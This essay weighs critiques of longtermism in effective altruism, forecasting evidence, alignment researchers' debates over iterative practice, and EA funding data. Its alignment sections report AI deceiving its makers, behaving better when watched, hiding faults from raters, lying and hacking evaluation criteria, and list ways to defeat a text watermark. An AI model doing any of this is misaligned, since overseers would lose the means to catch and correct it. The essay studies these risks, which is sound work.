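Even the weak conclusion rules out putting all of a community's people and money into projects that nobody can check at any stage, because the community would have no way to notice that it was failing. Cotton-Barratt more or less accepts this in the forum discussion of Masrani's essay. He says that attempts to shape futures that are hard to envision may come to nothing, or worse, because the feedback is so poor. He adds that working on problems people can foresee gives them experience and better judgement, and does some good along the way. He concludes that longtermists should still do the more distant work,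 but carefully, and connect it with what they learn from nearer problems.

### What longtermists said in reply

Chugg expected longtermists to complain that he had taken the word "ignore" too literally, and they did. MichaelA pointed out that longtermists mostly try to influence the far future through things that happen much sooner, such as whether humanity suffers an existential catastrophe. They therefore have a practical reason to care about the near term, whatever they think it is worth in itself. A commenter on Chugg's essay added that if work on current problems produces knowledge that will help the long-run future, strong longtermists should want people to do it. Masrani replied that he would fully support longtermism if that was what it meant.

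Someone who values work on a present problem only as a means may drop it when a better means turns up, or even make the problem worse. In a reply to MichaelA, David Manheim gave the example of twentieth-century economic planners who damaged communities and livelihoods for long-term growth that they had wrongly predicted. A participant in the discussion with Chugg doubted that longtermists would choose to work on global health and poverty, and thought they were more likely to choose improving institutional decision-making and the scientific process. So even if longtermists can show that they haven't given up on learning, they can still be accused of neglecting the poor.

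Others stressed how much the two agendas overlap. Fin Moorhouse, a host of the podcast *Hear This Idea*, cited renewable energy and lab-grown meat as examples of work that seems good on either view.

Another reply was that existential risks are present risks, since dangerous pathogens already exist and can escape from laboratories. Chugg agreed that nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change are real problems, and expected effective altruists to keep working on them if they abandoned longtermism. The two sides disagreed about AI, because Masrani did not consider human extermination by AI a current problem. That view was easier to defend in 2020 than in late 2026, when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher within about a year.

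Finally, some denied that attention is zero-sum. One commenter thought that attention to the present and attention to the long term help each other, since present problems provide feedback and thinking about the long term helps people decide which of them to tackle first. He guessed that if everyone accepted longtermism, over 90% of attention, and perhaps over 99%, would go to things that already look like problems. Chugg was tempted to concede the point, and said that his critique would then apply only to the remainder.

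Moorhouse also asked whether the world would learn less if effective altruists changed their priorities. It would probably not learn much less, because hospitals, ministries and companies find out every day whether their solutions to present problems work, whatever one small movement does. Chugg's argument has more force against a whole society that adopts longtermism, which is what Greaves and MacAskill had in mind when they wrote that much of what "we would prioritise in the world today would change". If only a small community adopts it, the danger is that its members get too little practice at discovering their mistakes.

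### Whether longtermism then adds anything

Chugg's answer to most of these replies was that longtermism "erodes our ability to make progress" to whatever extent it keeps people from working on real problems. If it does have them working on real problems, he was not sure what it added. Moorhouse summed this up as a dilemma in which strong longtermism is dangerous, useless or somewhere in between.

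This is a good answer to someone who defends longtermism only by pointing to overlaps with present-day concerns. If concern for people alive today already justifies renewable energy, funding it doesn't require a theory about the next million years. But longtermists can agree with everyone else about which problems are real and still rank them differently. Two donors who want to prevent pandemics can both learn from laboratories and real outbreaks, but they will fund different work. The one who counts only people alive now may spend most of her money on the outbreaks likeliest to happen in the next few years, while the longtermist will care much more about a rare engineered pathogen that could kill everybody.

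Moorhouse's recommendations included some he thought more or less unique to a milder longtermism, such as political representation for future generations, funding for the Biological Weapons Convention, and fair laws for advanced AI before it arrives. Some of these can be justified without longtermism, since a ban on biological weapons also protects people alive today. But it is hard to see why anyone would give future generations political representation except for their sake.

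A better objection for Chugg would be that nobody can test the ranking. A longtermist who works on pandemics will learn a lot about them, and practice can correct how she does the work, but she will never learn whether pandemics were the right problem to choose for the sake of people in the year 3000.

But much the same is true of choices between present causes. Another commenter pointed out that donors have no theory of how much a chicken can suffer compared with a human, but must still divide money between charities for people and charities for animals. Chugg answered that the best available explanation is that animals feel pain, and that this is reason enough to fight factory farming without putting numbers on their consciousness. A longtermist could argue similarly for preventing extinction.

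Greaves has raised a more general doubt about feedback. A trial of bed nets measures their effects over a few years, but not their effects on population, economic growth or politics a century later, and she thinks those unmeasured effects make up most of what matters. Masrani replied that nobody can see that far, that trials were never meant to, and that this is no reason to let a child starve. He is right about that last point, but if it is reasonable to hand out nets without knowing their distant effects, then the lack of distant feedback is not enough reason to reject a project aimed at the far future. Nets still have the advantage that people can observe their near-term benefits.

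### How much practice could achieve

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why transfer matters so much. Suppose that each trial on a near problem removes half of the faults that remain in a solution. Suppose also that a share *s* of the faults is common to the near problem and a far one, while the rest of the far problem's faults never show up in the near one. After *n* trials on the near problem:

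share of faults left in the far problem = *s* × (1/2)ⁿ + (1 − *s*)

Each trial halves the shared faults and leaves the others unchanged. If 60% of the faults are shared, ten trials remove nearly all of those, and about 40% of the original faults remain.

| Faults left after | 1 trial | 3 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near problem | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Far problem, 90% shared | 55% | 21% | 10% |
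| Far problem, 60% shared | 70% | 48% | 40% |
| Far problem, 30% shared | 85% | 74% | 70% |

After ten trials, more practice on the same problem is almost useless. If the near problem shares 60% of the far problem's faults, ten more trials would remove less than an additional tenth of a percentage point of the far problem's faults. Practicing on a near problem that shares 70% instead would remove about ten points more. People preparing for a far problem should therefore worry more about which near problem they choose than about how often they repeat it.

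Practice can also make people overconfident. After ten trials, a thousandth of the near problem's original faults remain, so the solution looks almost perfect to everyone who has used it. They could not tell from those trials that 40% of the far problem's faults remain.

Now suppose people can also think about the far problem directly, without tests, and that the effort of one trial spent this way removes 5% of the remaining faults. If the near problem shares 60% of the original faults, the first trial on it removes 30 percentage points and the fourth removes fewer than four. A fifth trial would remove 1.9 points, while the same effort spent on direct thinking would remove 2.2. On these numbers, people should practise on the near problem first and then switch to direct thinking, which fits the weak conclusion better than the strong one. Chugg would presumably say that untested thinking removes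 nothing. In that case people should keep practising, but they would never remove the 40% of faults that the near problem doesn't share.

Real trials are messier than this. Some remove no faults, some introduce new ones, and one fault may be worse than all the others combined. Practice may also make people better at spotting faults, including unfamiliar ones. That would also be a kind of transfer, and forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers have tried to measure it.

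### Whether forecasting skill lasts

Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history, because growing knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. As Masrani acknowledges, this argument still allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. It also doesn't seem to undermine some longtermist claims, such as the claim that extinction would be permanent, which holds whatever humanity might otherwise have discovered. But nobody can say which institutions will suit people in a thousand years without guessing what those people will know.

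Even where prediction is possible in principle, it is hard to measure how good people are at it. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds both global health and AI safety, past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score, and the information needed to check them is often missing.

The best direct evidence covers 25 years and comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had given the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions. The score is the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting an event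 as 1 and a non-event as 0, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
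| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show how someone would have scored by predicting the average frequency of change for every country. This comparison is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew what that frequency would be.

On nuclear weapons, specialists were slightly more accurate than non-specialists at five years and still more accurate at 25. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no lead at any range, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues take the results to suggest that forecasters who do better early on also lose accuracy more slowly. When they extended the curves, they found that shortly after the fifty-year mark, border forecasts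 became no better than answering 50% every time.

So skill at short-range forecasting can carry over to longer ranges, at least on some subjects. But the study was small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, including 15 nuclear specialists in total, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance, and they admit that the period was calm. Twenty-five years is also well short of the 100 years at which Greaves and MacAskill begin the far future.

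The forecasts of nuclear war raise a more serious problem for judging warnings of catastrophe by track record. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out. People who play down disasters score better while none occur, and they may keep doing so until one does. The specialists' better record also did not settle the longer-range question, since both groups put the chance of nuclear use within a century at about 40%.

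*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament, held in 2022, that asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about existential risk. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reported almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

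Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so this doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over long ranges. But it does mean that a donor can't use these records to decide which group to believe. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated how fast green technology would progress.

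One tournament result is awkward for Masrani, who had argued that climate forecasts are sound because they rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop at any time. In 2021 he gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can.) Yet over the first few years, individual forecasters, including experts, failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Trends do stop, and a rule that works for three years may fail over fifty.

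### Feedback as a reason to fund global health

Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing, made a more practical case in a 2021 interview with the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He saw feedback as one of the strengths of global health work. Donors can find out whether a programme helps people and use what they learn to choose the next one. A person can accept this argument without accepting Popper's philosophy or rejecting longtermism.

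Solutions to present problems are easier to test, but this advantage is easy to overstate. GiveWell bases its estimates on data that other researchers can contradict, and Chugg notes that such criticism would push GiveWell to improve them. But a commenter on his essay pointed out that much of the evidence for GiveWell's recommended charities probably comes from trials that began years ago in other places. A charity that now works somewhere new may not measure how many lives it saves there. So people who donate to bed nets also have to assume that results from one place or time will hold in another. Chugg agreed that donors should be sceptical of this, but said the assumptions behind GiveWell's models are far more modest than those needed to estimate the risk of nuclear war.

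Another commenter went further and suggested that bed nets might be the best charity for the far future too. Someone could reasonably believe that economic growth is good for the long run, that most attempts to improve the world fail when they lack evidence from trials, and that short feedback loops are the best way to cope with great uncertainty. The argument is weakest in assuming that nets lead to lasting growth, which no trial has tested. Thorstad's examples of bombed cities suggest that even very large shocks may have no lasting economic effect.

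Berger's argument works better without that step. It gives donors who want to help people alive today a reason to expect that they will succeed, and that they will notice if they don't. The same work could give longtermists experience of watching plausible programmes fail. A foundation with that experience might examine its AI grants more carefully, although a bed net programme and an AI laboratory may have few faults in common.

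## The practice argument in AI alignment, and the objection that there is only one chance

Researchers who want to practice for advanced AI can work on the AI systems that already exist. These may be early versions of the systems that people in AI safety fear, so their problems should have more in common with those of advanced AI than malaria does. Even people who consider the danger serious disagree about how much more.

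### Orthodox and Reform

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, while on leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI. Critics often called AI alignment a religion, and Aaronson replied that if so, it was now large enough to have branches. The Orthodox branch followed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for decades, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Aaronson placed himself in the Reform branch, along with a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

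| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers, within a decade or two | Also wars, climate and politics, which affect who builds AI |
| Public outreach | Limited value | Close to a duty |
| Main fear | An AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them | Just as much, people who use AI as a weapon |
| Research on existing systems | Limited interest | One of the only sources of feedback on safety ideas |
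| Speed | From harmless to murderous in hours or days | A slow train wreck, visible decades ahead |
| Drastic action to stop others from building dangerous AI | Perhaps necessary | Might cause the disaster |
| Mainstream science | Too slow | An ally to win over |
| Intelligence alone | Enough to take over the world | Needs electricity, machinery and probably human allies |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, defended the Orthodox side in the comments. He thought the first four rows were lopsided but basically right, and the last four were unfair. Another commenter objected that the contrast doesn't match the real groups, since many people who distrust public advocacy don't think humanity is doomed. That seems right, and the two names describe the ends of a range better than they describe two separate groups.

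### Data or a theory

The row on existing systems is the practice argument applied to AI. Aaronson gave his reasons in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast *AXRP*. He thinks a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or a supply of data, because researchers need something outside their own heads to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing, his own field, went decades with hardly any interesting experiments, but its theorists knew exactly what a quantum computer would be. Engineers in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, can explain almost none of their success mathematically, but they can try things on an enormous scale. Alignment had neither theory nor data for decades, and Aaronson stayed out of the field until language models gave researchers something to experiment on.

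Aaronson's premise is close to Chugg's, except that Aaronson also accepts a proof as a check. So if nobody can safely experiment on a superhuman AI, his premise is a reason to look for a mathematical theory of one. MIRI had tried something like this, but Aaronson saw no clear progress and pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't see much either.

Filan asked what stopping students from cheating with GPT had to do with the fate of civilization. Aaronson compared it to work on P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Nobody knows how close a solution is, but researchers have solved many problems that, as far as he can tell, had to be solved first. He also said that if today's AI can lead to a truly dangerous one, today's safety methods should be able to lead to the ones people will need. If it can't, he added, there may be less to worry about.

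That last step looks wrong, because a break in the line could just as well mean that we get no practice before dangerous AI arrives. Aaronson more or less granted this later in the interview, when he said that if AI jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed.

### Three benefits of near-term work

People who defend near-term work often fail to distinguish three benefits: testing ideas, making safety methods standard, and drawing in other scientists. Aaronson is mainly interested in testing. One of his projects at OpenAI was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's text that would let someone later prove where the text came from. In a talk in May 2023, he listed ways to defeat it. A student could ask for an essay with "pineapple" inserted between every two words and then delete the pineapples, which would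 destroy the signal because the scheme depended on short runs of consecutive words. Or the student could ask for the essay in Spanish and translate it. People can find such flaws in an afternoon and then try to fix them, but it isn't obvious what a better watermark would teach anyone about a superhuman AI.

Isaac Grosof, commenting on Aaronson's post, proposed a different benefit: if researchers get companies to adopt risk-reducing techniques now, those techniques will already be standard across the industry when highly dangerous systems arrive. This benefit depends less on new knowledge than the benefit of testing does, since even a well-understood method is useless if companies won't pay for it. But the method must still work on the dangerous systems. If it doesn't, the industry will have standardized the wrong method, and may trust it more because it has used it for years.

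The remaining benefit is that near-term work can draw more people into AI safety. In 2016 Baum reported that many in the AI community had reacted badly to the attention on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who later led the Center for AI Safety, thought that interesting problems and prestige would win over more of them than philosophical arguments would. In comments published in the *Alignment Newsletter*, he argued that a larger community would make safety methods cheaper and companies more likely to use them. He added that the community wouldn't grow if its members sneered at people whose work helps with both near-term and long-term safety. A researcher who joins to fix a chatbot can later move to a harder problem, even if nothing she learned about the chatbot applies to it. This benefit therefore depends less than the others on lessons transferring between AI systems, but it does require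 researchers to make that move.

### Earlier and fuller versions

Jacob Steinhardt made the case before Aaronson did, in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which he published in 2015 as a PhD student in machine learning. He argued that AI deserved as much engineering care as a bridge and, in the long run, probably more. Machine learning didn't yet meet even the ordinary standard. In one of his examples, a program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one set of documents but 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

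Steinhardt listed research that could start immediately, such as making AI decisions easier to inspect and finding ways for AI to learn human values. He expected much of it to improve existing products too. The following year, he and five other researchers published the cleaning robot example.

But Steinhardt also gave two reasons to doubt that practice would be enough. First, an AI that learns from experience and runs much faster than a human brain might change too quickly for trial and error. Second, experience corrects false beliefs much better than bad values, because an AI with wrong facts will make wrong predictions and may notice, while one with the wrong values might never encounter anything that exposes them.

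In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment closer to the feared problem. She noted that GPT-3 probably had enough medical information to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate the strangers. She wanted researchers to find such "narrowly superhuman" models, which outdo some people at a particular task, and get them to use the information they have to help those people. Rohin Shah, summarizing her proposal in the *Alignment Newsletter*, presented it as an answer to the complaint that good safety work is hard to do without feedback.

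Her main suggestion was "sandwiching", in which the model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. Suppose that the task is writing computer code:

1. Expert programmers train a model to write good code, which shows what it is capable of.
2. People who can't program then try to train it to the same standard, with whatever help they can get from other AI models or from splitting the work into small pieces.
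3. The researchers compare the results.

The people in the second step have to supervise a system that draws on more knowledge than they have, as everyone would with a superhuman AI, but here somebody can check the answers.

Cotra was unsure whether this would help with a model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. She hoped that weaker models would try "mini-treachery" first. She told Yudkowsky that his comments on a draft were far more positive than she had expected. He saw some value in testing whether a method could keep a model from fooling people who are easily fooled, while people who are harder to fool checked. The test would need a model that was still too weak to fool the checkers or to expect them.

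Near-term work can also do harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever has it, so an AI that does exactly what its users intend could still lead to disaster. Cotra had already considered whether the kind of work she proposed would speed up AI. At the time, the world spent roughly a hundred times as much on AI as on that work. She calculated that each dollar spent on the work would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI in the same proportion as it advanced alignment. She thought that unlikely, though she admitted that an exciting demonstration might attract a lot of money. Her calculation doesn't address Nielsen's concern about power.

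In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman thought the feared problem might not arise. They distinguished AI that produces work people can judge on the spot, such as software, from AI that pursues its own plans over years. They expected people with the first kind to be able to compete with the second, because the world is too chaotic for cleverness to help much with long plans. As evidence they cited test scores from the Swedish army, where the heads of large companies had scored lower than doctors, though they earned three times as much. But differences among Swedes are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman also wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains an AI to pursue a reward, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings.

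Barak and Edelman's practical advice doesn't depend on that forecast. A society can stop bad actors by preventing the act, by deterring it, or by bringing people up not to want to do it. They thought AI safety had concentrated on the last of these and neglected prevention. Software that programmers can prove secure will keep out human criminals today, even if a hostile AI never appears, and it might keep out such an AI if one does.

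### The first critical try

Yudkowsky had set out the opposing case earlier in 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". The part that bears on practice goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. Researchers can safely make mistakes only below that level.
3. Whatever makes the AI safe below that level must therefore still work above it, where the AI has options it never had before.
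4. If it doesn't work, nobody will be left to fix it.

Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, as science usually does. He thinks they have neither, because within about two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He points out that AI researchers took decades to replace one standard component of neural networks with a much simpler one that works better.

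He also expects some problems to stay hidden until it is too late, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. If this deception appears about midway through the problems, half of the others will first appear after it, when researchers can no longer trust what they see. He grants that researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real versions. In terms of the formula for faults in a near and a far problem, he thinks the fatal faults are the ones the two problems don't share.

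Some of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be only one critical try but argue that people can still learn something before it. Yudkowsky doesn't entirely deny this, since he says that weaker systems can yield all sorts of information. Engineers can likewise test every part of a parachute before anyone jumps. But an AI system, unlike a parachute, might behave better when it is being watched, which would make the tests less reliable.

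In his reply to Aaronson, Kokotajlo guessed that people might have the means to destroy the world with AI for about a year before AI could deceive them and plan for itself, with a 5% chance that they would do it. He put the risk from misaligned AI much higher. He conceded the main premise of the practice argument, writing that "humans have a terrible track record of solving problems without feedback from reality", but this made him pessimistic because he thought feedback about dangerous AI would be very hard to get. He asked how the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, could show anyone which methods would work on an agent that might be deceiving them.

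The question is a fair one about an image generator. It is a weaker objection to experiments on language models that can be asked to deceive people. Aaronson had such experiments in mind when he answered a similar point from Filan.

Most engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if this method works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to improve the odds should mostly prepare for cases where the method fails.

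This would answer Aaronson's question, in his talk, about what better agenda the pessimists had. But it assumes that people will do enough practice in time if practice can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have an 80% chance of survival if trial and error can work, and that more near-term research would raise this to 90%. If trial and error can't work, their chance is 5%, and the same effort spent on other research would raise it to 6%. Near-term research is then the better choice if the chance that trial and error can work is above about 9%. If people already have a 99% chance of survival when trial and error can work, and more research adds only half a point, the threshold rises to two thirds. Wentworth's advice therefore depends on how safe people would be without extra research if trial and error can work. Grosof's worry about what companies will adopt is a reason to doubt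 that people would be very safe in that case.

### How suddenly the danger comes

Aaronson and Kokotajlo disagreed less about speed than the contrast between decades and hours suggests. Kokotajlo expected the change to take between a few months and a few years, and he objected that even Yudkowsky often talked about periods as long as six months.

Aaronson told Filan that he expected deceit to improve gradually, like other skills. When someone asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote code with a condition openly labelled "not five". Aaronson compared this attempt at deceit to a preschooler's. He expected to see AI fool one person and fail with another long before it could fool everybody.

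Events since then have supported shorter forecasts, but it is still unclear whether there will be a sudden jump. In 2025, MIRI's *The Problem* said that AI able to do anything a human can appeared to be within reach. The AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would also leave little time. If the dangerous stage lasts a year, people can still learn from mistakes, though perhaps only a few times. A method that needs ten rounds of testing, each lasting a few months, would take too long.

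### Whether failures show themselves

Gradual change helps only if people can see what is going wrong. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. They stop reporting errors, so he sees fewer messages even as the product gets worse. Wentworth thinks the same happens with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to give answers that rate well. The training fixes some faults, but it also favors any fault the raters overlook. This is a serious problem for the practice argument because it doesn't require an especially clever AI, and companies could practice for years and mainly get better at hiding evidence of faults.

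Other failures are slow, or nobody thinks to look for them. Laboratory tests showed that leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but the harm to people emerged only after decades of large-scale use. Wentworth also imagined someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works perfectly, and never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, similarly warns in *AI safety seems hard to measure* that it may be hard to know whether safety research has succeeded.

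Some failures have been visible, though, and they changed Aaronson's mind. In 2025 he read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a post about the book, he wrote that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked developers' evaluation criteria, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. He now wanted governments to be more cautious and regretted that he had needed "empirical reality" to persuade him. His change of mind fits his view that researchers learn from data. It is weaker evidence that people will catch the failures that matter most, because they know only about the deception they detect.

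Kokotajlo replied by quoting Scott Alexander's complaint that once real AI arrived, the company responsible used the dumbest short-term strategy and had no incentive to change it until it failed. Another commenter said that the people who had worried about AI ten years earlier had achieved nothing significant on alignment, since most useful work requires an AI to work on. Aaronson agreed that in 2008 he couldn't see what anyone was supposed to do. He added that Yudkowsky's warnings might even have hastened the danger, because they played a part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. But by 2025 he thought there were straightforward things to ask for, such as more alignment research and safety regulation.

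### Whether anyone could recover

Aaronson still doubted that an AI could build robot factories and cover the Earth with self-copying machines within days, and suspected that this scenario left out practical obstacles. If he is right, people might survive the first serious failure and learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get around such obstacles, and that a plan that depends on them risks everyone's life.

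The disagreement doesn't follow the line between Orthodox and Reform very neatly. Max Harms works at MIRI, yet in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) he defended the possibility that careful practice could work. He imagined an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people, under close watch, that mostly lets its makers correct it or shut it down. Could they improve it step by step until it was fully safe? He estimated a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the attempt, a 50% chance that deception would, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal would. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

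0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms called this thinking out loud, and he would still consider the project reckless. He argued only that it isn't certain to fail. Wentworth, who was sure it would fail, replied that training can reward an AI for writing text that sounds as if it had searched its own mind for problems, but can't reward it for actually searching, and that faking the search may be easier.

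Harms compared the AI to an algebra student. A teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an explanation, and at some point can reasonably conclude that the student knows algebra. Wentworth answered that people who measure a proxy for something they can't see usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the proxy. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a proxy can be checked wherever somebody knows the truth. Researchers could give a weak model a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. If they regularly did, Harms would have some grounds for his 11%, at least for models no better at hiding things than the one tested.

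## Where the money goes and what members say they want

Effective altruist organizations publish a good deal about what effective altruists fund, which nobody could infer from the arguments for longtermism. About half of the money these organizations moved in 2025 went to global health.

### The spending records

The broadest recent count, Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), covers more than 70 organizations that evaluate charities or raise money for them. It puts their total for 2025 at about $2 billion, roughly 60% more than the year before. Moore works for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income. He sorted the money by cause with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls the result rough. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives a similar breakdown for 2019, when the total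 was about $416 million, with the same warning.

| Share of the money | Global health | Catastrophic risk | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, 2019 | 44% | 23% | 13% |
| Whole movement, 2025 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, 2025 | 40% | 20% | 10% |

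Catastrophic risk here mainly means AI and pandemics. The figures for the two years don't cover quite the same organizations, but global health's share is at least as large now as it was in 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruism gave up on helping the poor to focus on AI.

Over the last year alone, however, funding for catastrophic risk grew from about 20% of the total (roughly $240 million) in 2024 to about 30% (roughly $600 million). Spending on all other causes also grew, from roughly $960 million to $1.4 billion, even though their share of the total fell.

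Most of the money for catastrophic risk comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. A little over $200 million came from other donors and the rest from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. How the movement divides its money between causes therefore depends heavily on one couple and their advisers. Among the other organizations in Moore's count, the share of money going to catastrophic risk fell by half in 2025, partly because gifts to GiveWell roughly doubled.

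Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, explains that by early 2025 better AI models had made safety experiments easier, and that researchers were short of money and people more than of promising ideas. Berger, who used to lead the foundation's global health work, writes that he at first doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now sees continued fast progress in AI as the default.

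The $157 million in safety grants is less than a sixth of what the foundation gave that year. Spent on malaria nets, it would save some 28,500 people at GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life, if the price held for so large a sum. Counting only people alive today, the safety grants do more good than that if they lower the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 280,000. Nobody has measured whether they do. Berger says the foundation's grants to proven health programmes have saved over 100,000 lives so far.

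Moore's count probably understates spending on AI. Several funders did not share their figures, and one of them, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, probably gives more than $10 million a year. The count also covers only donations, so it leaves out safety researchers who work for AI companies and governments. It has no category for discrimination or surveillance by AI, which critics from AI ethics study.

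### A decline that came from missing data

Funding totals like these can be misleading. In *Historical EA funding data*, Rubens (2025) combined records from five funders, removed duplicate grants and adjusted for inflation. He had data for only part of 2025. GiveWell's records looked complete through the end of June, so he doubled the first half to estimate the full year.

He concluded that grants had fallen steadily since 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX eliminated a major source of the movement's money. He also concluded that global health was losing money to AI and other longtermist causes, a shift that seemed to be taking hold in 2025.

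Readers soon found gaps in Rubens's estimates. Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. He had also left out Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, two large organizations that advise donors. When he added the new figures, the overall decline disappeared, and GiveWell's grants held steady while other funding grew. He wrote that he no longer endorsed some of his observations.

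The correction refutes the first conclusion and weakens the second. If GiveWell's grants were flat while the total rose, global health received a smaller share of the money but not less money. Moore's later count makes even the smaller share doubtful, since it puts 2025 donations to GiveWell at about $490 million, excluding any from Coefficient Giving. That figure counts donations to GiveWell, while the earlier ones count its grants, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who had quoted the first estimate, about $195 million, as proof that AI was taking money from the poor would have been badly wrong.

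The readers also disagreed about what counts as a squeeze on funding. One pointed out that between 2022 and 2024, grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist work and 23% for animals. Another replied that global health still lost the most dollars. Both can be right, because global health started with much more funding.

A third reader pointed out that many funders pay for well-tested health programmes without calling themselves effective altruists, and that they may supply most of the money that goes to the charities the movement admires. Better data won't solve this problem. Rubens now sends people to a newer website. Foerster says in *EA Grants Database* (2026) that he built it to be easy to maintain and updates it by running a script that collects funders' published data. On the day he announced it, a reader noticed a fault that hid every Coefficient Giving grant since September,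 and Foerster fixed it.

### A fund that gives almost everything to AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spends its money very differently from the movement as a whole. Most of that money comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whom Torres criticized. In 2025 the fund allocated about $34 million to 89 organizations. Roughly $29 million, or 86%, went to work on AI, and $2.6 million went to work on pandemics and other biological threats. The rest went to causes such as forecasting, longevity and fertility. In earlier years the fund supported a wider range of work, including efforts to prevent nuclear war.

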